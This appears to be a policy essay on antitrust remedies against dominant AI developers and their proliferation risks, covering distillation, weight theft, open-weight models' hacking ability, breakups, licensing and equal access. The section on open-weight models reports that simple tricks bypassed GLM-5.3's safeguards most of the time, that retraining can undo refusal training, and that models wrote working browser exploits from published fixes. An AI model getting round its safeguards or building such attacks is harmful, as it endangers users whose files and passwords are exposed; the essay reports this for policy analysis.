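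In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The three US security agencies alleged in a joint advisory (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024, and had got around bans on Chinese customers by using resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

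The agencies could still be right even though billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions on which developers train a large model. Late in training, a small amount of good data can improve a model substantially. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that training on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with its R1 model, made much smaller models far better at mathematics.

Some details of the accusation are less credible. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable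 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which is long enough to influence the last stages of training but not to build a model from scratch.

Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, given how much of their own engineering these companies have published. Nobody has measured how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

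### Staff, papers and stolen files

Engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs, as Bell's crystal expert did when he joined Texas Instruments. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 two Chinese companies hired senior researchers from American ones, ByteDance from Google and Tencent from OpenAI. California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can usually move straight to another laboratory. Trade-secret law protects specific confidential information, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed.

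Published research spreads AI methods widely. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper. Leading American developers now publish much less, but other companies often work out the unpublished methods and publish them. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and an account of how it had trained the model to reason, so any well-equipped developer could try the method.

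Theft could transfer the most capability, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Weights can leak easily once outsiders hold a copy, as happened with two models, neither of them the most capable of its time. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

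The known intrusions at leading developers have mostly exposed things other than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to benefit China. The documents could help someone train a model but did not contain one. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents run by a security start-up, Cathedral, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. Anthropic said the breach exposed some customer details but no weights or source code. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

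This is moderately reassuring about weights, but a skilled intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. The public lag also understates how much theft matters, because a thief could take an unreleased model.

### What open-weight models can already do

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a dangerous capability reaching the public. Z.ai released the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos had done that spring. In the study's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected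 Claude models. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Independent work supports the finding about capability. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave published fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser to GLM-5.3. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. A user who merely opened a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

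Moonshot tried to limit this sort of use before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, says the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these precautions. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the previous model's score as 33%. So the filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Much of the rest probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring and publishing the effect, but the model that anyone can now download is still much better at hacking than its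 predecessor.

The damage done by open-weight models is harder to estimate. Software companies disclosed so many serious flaws in October 2026 that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on security teams may mean the system is working, because more people are now finding and fixing flaws. Defenders use these models too, and a count of disclosures does not separate their use from attackers' use.

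Governments could change how quickly AI capability spreads without a remedy. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. InternetUA reports that in October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict tools that find flaws automatically. If those rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models, open-weight models would probably fall further behind the frontier, because the leading ones are Chinese.

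### Why weights differ from hosted access

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. The developer can log those requests, block dangerous ones, ban customers, repair failed safeguards or withdraw the model. These controls are imperfect, as the distillation campaigns show, but they let the developer respond when it discovers a problem.

AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes weights. People can make further copies, run them on private computers without monitoring, and retrain them. A modest amount of further training can often undo what developers did to make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did, should be harder to reverse because the model has to learn the missing skills, but a recipient with suitable data can teach them.

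The same features make open-weight models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can examine how it works inside. No supplier can withdraw or change it without warning.

A private transfer of weights to one company falls between hosted access and publication. The recipient can keep logs and ban users as the developer did, if it wants to and knows how. But the developer has to rely on the recipient's security and cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

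### What a recipient still needs

Running the largest open-weight models takes powerful hardware. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up half a byte, so the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, roughly the entire memory of a server with eight top-end AI chips. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes, which one or two such chips can hold.

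A recipient can rent this hardware, so the cost keeps out few serious attackers. AISI estimated that one long attack attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with closed models. People with only a home computer have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

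Training a frontier model from scratch is a much higher barrier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anyone who obtains finished weights avoids most of the expense of training.

The skill a recipient needs depends on the task. In AISI's simulated attack, the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders, whereas a real attacker has to find a way in and avoid setting off alarms. The Firefox attack took less skill to use, but somebody still had to set up the system, lure victims to the page and act before the update arrived.

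Biology also requires practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But very few people in either group completed the whole set, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

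The models in that trial were also about a year and a half old by December 2026. By most estimates of the lag, open-weight models had caught up with them by early 2026. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the open-weight models of early 2026 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro or about what an AI model could do for people with laboratory training.

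## What each remedy would transfer, and to whom

A company that receives the weights of a finished model avoids most of the cost of building one. A company that receives shares, a patent licence or an account on someone else's servers does not. Remedies against a dominant AI developer therefore carry very different risks, depending on what changes hands:

| Remedy | What changes hands | Who receives it | New holders of the weights | Reversible? |
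| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling cloud companies' stakes in developers | Shares | Other investors | None | Mostly |
| Separating models from cloud, chips or applications | Whole businesses, with their staff | New owners or new companies | None, if one company keeps the models | With difficulty |
| Splitting one developer in two | Staff, computers and a full copy of the models | Two successors | One | No |
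| Licensing patents | Permission to use published inventions | Any applicant | None | Yes, except for what licensees have learned |
| Licensing weights or source code | A working copy | Licensees | One per licensee, if weights are included | No |
| Sharing user data | Records of what people asked and did | Approved competitors | None | Only the raw records |
| Equal access to hosted models | A service | Customers, including competitors | None | Yes |
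| Equal access to computing power | Time on chips | Customers, including competitors | None at first | Yes, except for models already trained |

### Selling cloud companies' stakes

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A forced sale of one of these stakes would transfer the shares to new investors and the proceeds to the seller. The developer would keep its model weights, safety staff and security arrangements.

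The sale might achieve little, because a cloud company's influence depends on contracts as well as shares. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) reports that Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without gaining a vote in how the company is run. Selling its stake would not cancel Microsoft's contractual right to use OpenAI's technology. For safety, who buys the stake could matter more. An investor who wanted quick returns might press a developer to release models sooner, and a developer that lost a rich backer might spend less on safety.

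Barnett, a law professor, thinks cloud companies' investments in AI developers usually help competition. The cloud companies have money and computers, the developers have research skill, and ordinary venture investors may be unwilling to risk the billions involved. Microsoft's support helped OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer. Barnett warns that if regulators block such partnerships, only the largest technology companies will be able to afford to build models, and they will do so in-house.

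A ban on minority stakes could make it more common for large companies to acquire a developer's people and know-how without buying the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of the developer Inflection AI and licensed its technology, for an estimated total of more than $1 billion. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that year for an estimated $2.5 billion. A small developer's safety team might not survive such a deal.

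Barnett also points out that the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened. OpenAI had promised to buy cloud services only from Microsoft. In January 2025 the companies reduced that promise to a right of first refusal, and in October they dropped that right too. OpenAI has since used other suppliers, including Google. This is good evidence against a permanent lock-in, but pressure from regulators may have contributed to the change. British and American authorities had been examining the partnership since late 2023, and IBM had also changed its behaviour under investigation without being ordered to.

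### Separating models from cloud, chips or applications

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They would consider separating the cloud from the layers above it, so that a cloud company could not favour its own models. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in.

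Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation partly because it is easy to police, since a company is either in the forbidden business or not. Enforcing an equal-treatment rule requires inspectors who can spot subtle favouritism, or complaints from customers who may be afraid to annoy their supplier. But a separated cloud company could still turn customers away or overcharge them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules where one company dominates.

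The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists more drastic options. Governments could make the large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keep model developers out of other AI markets, and stop chip designers from investing in developers. The investment ban would affect Nvidia, which by Barnett's count invested in 61 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025.

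Google works in all four layers. A separation could move its models, researchers and safety staff to a new company without requiring an extra copy of the weights. But the new company would have to run its models on someone else's machines, probably Google's at first. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent computers this way, so the arrangement can work. After a break-in, though, the developer and the data-centre owner may each think the other was responsible, as happened with the broken rail at Hatfield. The separation order should therefore specify who investigates and who can shut the model down.

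Separating models from applications would be harder. ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's models, brings in about two-thirds of the company's revenue. If OpenAI had to sell ChatGPT, it would also lose the accounts and conversations that help it notice misuse, and the buyer would have to build its own team to detect misuse. But the buyer could switch to another developer's models if OpenAI's became unreliable or unsafe, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to be careful.

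The boundary between model and application is also less clear than the one between railways and coal. A model that can browse the web, write programs and run them is already most of an application, so the parties could argue for years about whether a new feature belonged to the model or the application.

### One developer becomes two

Suppose a developer stores its strongest model at four sites, protects them with one security team and employs 200 safety researchers. It sells no access to competitors. A court could split the company's staff and customers equally between two successors and give both the model's weights, because neither could compete without them. Or it could leave the company whole and order it to serve ten competitors on equal terms.

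| | Before | After a split | With equal hosted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that hold the weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stored copies | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Security perimeters around the weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety teams | 1 team of 200 | 2 teams of 100 | 1 team of 200 |
| Competitors that can build on the model | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Companies that can develop it further | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The figure of eight copies is based on each successor having as many sites as the original company. A security perimeter means everything an intruder has to get past, including staff, machines and software.

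If a breakup creates two companies that each have an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the risk that somebody steals the weights rises from 5% to 9.75%. The successors would start with the same software and suppliers, so their weaknesses would overlap and the combined risk would be somewhat lower. But each would have only half the security staff. If that raised each company's risk to 7%, the combined risk could reach 13.5%.

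The danger from the extra copies of the weights would fade within months as open-weight models caught up. The danger from the second research programme would last longer, because each successor company would train its own next model. There would soon be two new sets of weights to protect and two companies racing to improve them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this kind of race between three developers. A developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing sooner and a better chance of winning the market, but it considers only its own share of the damage an accident would do to everyone. A split would add another company with these incentives. In the model, a rule for all developers reduces risk much more than restraint by one of them. A court that splits a developer should therefore put both successors under the same safety rules, although its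 order could not bind the rest of the industry.

Two safety teams could catch dangers that one would miss. If each team missed a particular danger 20% of the time, and the teams worked independently and shared their results, both would miss it only 4% of the time. Teams at real successor companies would both miss it more often than that, at least at first, because their researchers would have trained together and would use the same tests. Some specialist teams are also too small to divide. A company with six experts on biological weapons would become two companies with three each, both running the same tests.

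The court could reduce these risks by giving the weights to one successor and giving the other temporary hosted access while the latter trained its own model, much as Google must temporarily supply its competitors with search results. The second successor would be a weak competitor for a year or two, but it could build its security before it had anything dangerous to protect.

### Licensing patents, weights and source code

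A patent licence would have little effect on either competition or proliferation in frontier AI, because developers keep their most valuable methods secret. The exception would be a company that used patents to keep others out, as Bell could before 1956. The licence would not change any company's safety staff or security.

An order to share unpublished methods would matter more. In the race model, nobody can gain a lead by rushing when every developer receives every finding at once, so each developer's incentives come closer to those of a coordinated industry. That is an argument for the order, but the order would also give the methods to the developer with the weakest security.

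A licence for model weights would transfer much more. If ten companies received the weights, eleven would have to guard them. With the same 5% annual risk of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 43%. Ending the licence later would not guarantee the return of the copies.

Weights are only part of what makes a hosted model safe. Developers also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and employ people to investigate suspicious accounts. A licence that covered only the weights would transfer none of this. A decree should require the developer to provide the screening software and train the licensee's staff, as IBM had to train independent repairers in 1956.

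The licence's duration may be its most important term. A one-time licence would lose most of its commercial value within a year, so competitors would ask for every new model too. A licence that covered new models would be far riskier, because each licensee would receive every new capability on the day the developer finished it, instead of months later.

A company that received a developer's source code, including its training programs and recipes, could make its own later models if it had enough chips. It would be a more independent competitor than a company that licensed finished weights, but the original developer could not predict or control its future models.

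### Sharing user data

The European Union has already ordered Google to share search data with AI developers (ABC News, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, July 2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that competing search engines and AI chatbots will receive daily search records, including the user's region, for five years at prices based on cost.

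Anonymisation is the main difficulty. Rare searches are the most useful to a competitor, which already has plenty of data on common ones, but they are also the most likely to identify somebody. Google lost its fight to remove more than 90% of the unique queries, which would have protected privacy but made the data much less useful to rivals. The National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* (2025) warns that people can sometimes recover sensitive search histories from anonymised data, so Google's concern had some basis.

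Conversations with a chatbot would be more sensitive than searches, because people describe illnesses, paste in contracts and upload their employers' code. A recipient could delete the records when the order ended, but models trained on them would retain some of the information.

The records would also contain the chatbot's answers, and a competitor that trained on them would be distilling the stronger model with a court's permission. A popular assistant produces far more answers every day than DeepSeek needed to improve its smaller models. An order could avoid most of this problem by covering users' questions and ratings but not the chatbot's answers.

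Narechania and Sitaraman suggest federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. This would protect privacy better than handing over records. But all the companies would depend on the same model and share its flaws, and someone would have to be responsible for fixing those flaws.

### Equal access to a hosted model

An order for equal hosted access leaves the weights, the safety team and most of the responsibility with the developer. But when a competitor resells access, the developer may see only the competitor's account, not the person using the model. The order would need to specify which company checks users and which is responsible for a failure.

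Monitoring also creates a conflict of interest. A developer that checks requests for misuse could learn how a competitor's product works and copy it. Safety staff would need to see those requests, but product teams should not.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells access to its model and also has an application of its own. The developer can harm competing applications without raising its price, by giving them slower responses, lower limits or fewer features. Poor service sends some of their users to the developer's application, but it also drives away competitors who were paying for access:

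service gap = (gain from winning rivals' users − loss of access fees) ÷ cost of better service

The first two terms measure the effect of a small change in service, and the last measures how quickly the cost of good service rises. The gap is larger when the developer's own application is very profitable, and smaller when access fees are high or competitors can easily move to another developer. By this reasoning, Anthropic had little reason to mistreat most customers in early 2026, because about 80% of its revenue came from business customers and paid access. Coding may have been an exception, because Claude Code competed with tools that ran on Anthropic's models.

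The direction of these incentives is plausible, but the model's figures deserve little weight. Besanson puts Google's service gap at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 and says readers can reproduce it from the published values. But with those values, the formula gives at most 0.16, whatever the companies' market shares. The paper also assumes a single dominant supplier, whereas business customers had at least three.

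Besanson's proposed test for favouritism is more useful. An auditor would send identical requests through the developer's own application and through the service it sells to competitors, at the same time of day and over several months. They would then compare speed, errors and limits, allowing for ordinary variation.

An incident from early 2026 shows why this would help. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to a newer model. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A capacity shortage or a change in how people used the model could also have explained the complaints, and outsiders had no records from which to determine the cause.

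### When the strongest model is for vetted users only

Equal access is hardest to apply when a developer considers a model too dangerous to sell to everyone. A competitor denied access loses business whether or not the danger is real. Besanson's test for such cases multiplies two numbers, the tier gap and exclusivity. The tier gap is how much better the restricted model is than the one on general sale, as a share of the restricted model's ability. Exclusivity is the proportion of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. In Besanson's test, an arrangement deserves scrutiny if the result is above 0.2.

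For Claude Mythos, Besanson estimates a tier gap of 0.25 to 0.40 in cybersecurity and an exclusivity of 0.95, for a score of 0.24 to 0.38. Exclusivity should be almost 1, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and only about a dozen named partners, but that hardly changes the result. The bigger problem is that the score rises when a developer gives fewer people access to a dangerous model, so almost any careful release of a much stronger model would trigger an investigation.

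Everything then depends on the exception for safety. In Besanson's model, a restriction benefits society if it prevents more damage than it causes through weaker competition. (The printed equation adds the remaining damage to welfare when it should subtract it, but the text makes the intention clear.) Suppose unrestricted release would cause $10 billion of expected damage and the restriction would prevent 60% of it. The restriction is worth having if it costs customers and competitors less than $6 billion. Nobody can estimate these amounts well for a new model, so Besanson would presume that a restriction is legitimate if the developer meets three conditions:

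- It publishes its reasons for restricting access.
- It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

Besanson concludes that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, citing its admission of two competitors, Google and Microsoft. This is weak evidence of fairness, because both companies had invested in Anthropic, and Besanson also says Microsoft had no foundation model of its own. Admitting a competitor with no financial ties to Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

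The conditions also do not address whether the restriction prevents any harm. A developer could publish sincere reasons, admit a balanced group of partners and still be wrong about the danger. The conditions do not cover the developer's own use of the model either. If its coding team can use a restricted model to improve a product while competing coding companies cannot, the restriction gives the developer a commercial advantage even if the danger is real.

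### Who should decide that a refusal is about safety

The developer usually knows the most about a new model and can act fastest, but it benefits if a competitor is denied access to the model. An antitrust judge is independent but slow, and has no facilities for testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test models, but they have no particular skill in judging competition.

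Under a sensible procedure, the developer could refuse access immediately but would have to send its evidence to the testing agency within days. The agency would check whether the model had the dangerous ability and whether the applicant could control it. The competition authority would then decide whether the refusal was broader than the danger required, and either side could appeal to a court. One body has to make the final decision, or nobody will weigh the whole risk, as with the railways' chlorine shipments.

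The Google search decree is a partial precedent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the government plaintiffs, advised by the technical committee, decide whether each applicant met the conditions for receiving Google's data. Google had wanted the judge to make these decisions, but the court let it object to them.

Any restriction should also expire. Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things, keeping the restricted model from competitors protects only the developer's sales. Mythos might still have been better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks, but once GLM-5.3's weights were public, Anthropic should have had to show how much better.

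### Equal access to computing power

A remedy could require chip makers and cloud companies to serve AI developers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest this for chips, at least until they become less scarce, and for cloud services, whose prices would have to be public and uniform. Customers would receive time on machines, not models or secrets, and suppliers could stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

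However, a model trained on those machines would remain after the contract ended. Of the eight remedies, this one is the most likely to produce new frontier developers rather than new users of existing models. Each new developer would need its own security and safety staff, who are scarce, and might have little experience. This could be good for competition but also add more developers to a dangerous race.

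Equal treatment is hard to define when capacity is scarce. If a cloud company can fill only 60% of its orders, it could give every customer, including its own research laboratory, 60% of what they ordered. This would slow the leading developer and speed up the others. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution.

Suppliers of computing power are also well placed to look for dangerous users, because everyone who trains a large model needs what they sell. Narechania and Sitaraman note that cloud companies would screen their customers more carefully if they were liable for misuse, or if the law required users to have a licence. They acknowledge that this could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A duty to serve everyone would have to let suppliers ask customers how they will use the machines, which IBM's 1956 decree did not.

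Some of the extra access could go to people who check models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that university researchers often lack the computing power to test the leading companies' claims. Narechania and Sitaraman propose that governments build a public cloud, which could help these researchers without creating another commercial competitor at the frontier.

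### Acting early, and how many developers to have

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to set rules before a monopoly forms. They think the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to gain political and economic power. They do not expect open models to solve the problem, because those models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds.

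Barnett compares this to arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed. Digital markets often change leaders suddenly, as they did when the iPhone displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. He also thinks critics should compare AI partnerships with realistic alternatives, not with an ideal market in which small developers raise billions of dollars elsewhere.

The evidence supports Narechania and Sitaraman on chips, where Nvidia has kept its dominance, and Barnett on models, where business customers moved quickly from OpenAI to Anthropic. A rule about chips or cloud services is therefore less likely to become obsolete than one aimed at whichever developer is ahead.

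The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, supported the government's cases against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft. CCIA (2025) welcomed the court's refusal to break up Google and warned that sharing search data "could significantly impact privacy and national security." Google's membership gives the association an interest in the outcome, but its support for the earlier cases suggests that it does not oppose all antitrust enforcement.

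A separate argument for restraint is that a few companies are easier to oversee than many. An agency with 30 expert evaluators could place ten in each of three companies, but only one in each of thirty. With few developers, dangerous model weights are held in fewer places, and a government that needs to stop a training run knows which company to contact. One company can also apply a lesson from an accident to all its models, as the owners of several nuclear reactors could.

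Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, expects the opposite, arguing that powerful companies find it easier to shape, block or fight regulation and that a concentrated industry is more vulnerable to supply failures and shared weaknesses. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds that leading developers have an incentive to underestimate and under-report risks so they can release models sooner. An agency that supervises three companies may come to depend on them for information, as telephone regulators depended on AT&T.

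Marciniak's objection applies even to a perfectly safe model. A dominant supplier can decide who may use an important service and for what purpose, which he calls a form of private government. He thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the supplier, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. He does not think size is wrong in itself.

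The argument for fewer developers depends on the government having the legal power to inspect and stop them. Without that power, concentration strengthens the companies without making the public safer. But splitting a developer would do little to address Marciniak's concern, because both successors could impose the same rules on users. A right to appeal a refusal would help more and would not require another copy of the weights.

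### Safeguards, and how a dominant company could abuse them

A decree that opened a developer's technology to others could include several protections:

- **Vetted recipients.** A decree could start from the conditions for receiving Google's search data. For AI, the check should also cover whether the recipient can detect dangerous use by its own customers.
- **Security tests before the transfer.** An audit afterwards is useful for a service that the developer can withdraw. For weights, hired experts should try to break into the recipient's systems first.
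- **Hosted access by default.** A recipient that wants weights should have to explain why it cannot do the same work on the developer's servers.
- **Limits on export and resale.** Like the 1956 Bell decree, an order could exclude companies under foreign control. It would also have to cover resale, given the reports of Chinese customers buying through resellers.
- **Staged release.** Security teams could receive a dangerous model first, then vetted competitors, then other customers, with a date for reviewing each stage.

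The dominant company can dispute each of these protections. In the search case, Google (2025) objected that the government's definition would let too many companies qualify, and that recipients who resold its data would endanger users' privacy and security. Courthouse News reported that a Justice Department lawyer urged the judge not to place too many limits on who could qualify. Google's objection to resale served its own interests, but it would be a good one for AI models too.

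*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler tactics from European experience, such as exploiting gaps in the procedure or choosing a design that obeys the order but works badly for competitors. It recommends testing the company's systems before the company puts them into use, protecting competitors from retaliation, and treating any dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a likely problem. It attributes the success of Microsoft's technical committee largely to having people in the company's offices who could interview employees, read source code and test products. One of the contributors works for DuckDuckGo, which stands to receive Google's data, but most of the advice is sound regardless.

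Vetting can also reveal applicants' sensitive information to the company they want to compete with. To qualify for Google's data, applicants must submit detailed business plans. Google wanted its outside lawyers to see those plans automatically, while a group of states wanted to keep them from everyone connected with Google, including its lawyers, unless the judge ordered otherwise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May lets Google ask for the information behind a recommendation if Google believes in good faith that it needs that information to decide whether to object. The judge will settle disputes about the plans. An AI developer's application would also describe weaknesses in its security, which is a strong reason to show that part only to independent testers.

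Deadlines are the hardest protection to get right. Without them, a dominant company can delay a competitor for years, as Bell delayed the maker of the Hush-A-Phone. But a rule that approved every application after 30 days would be reckless for model weights. If testing was unfinished at the deadline, a better rule would give the applicant hosted access, with the developer's normal screening, until the testers were done. The developer would then gain little by stalling, and an applicant that later failed the security test would have no copy of the weights to return.
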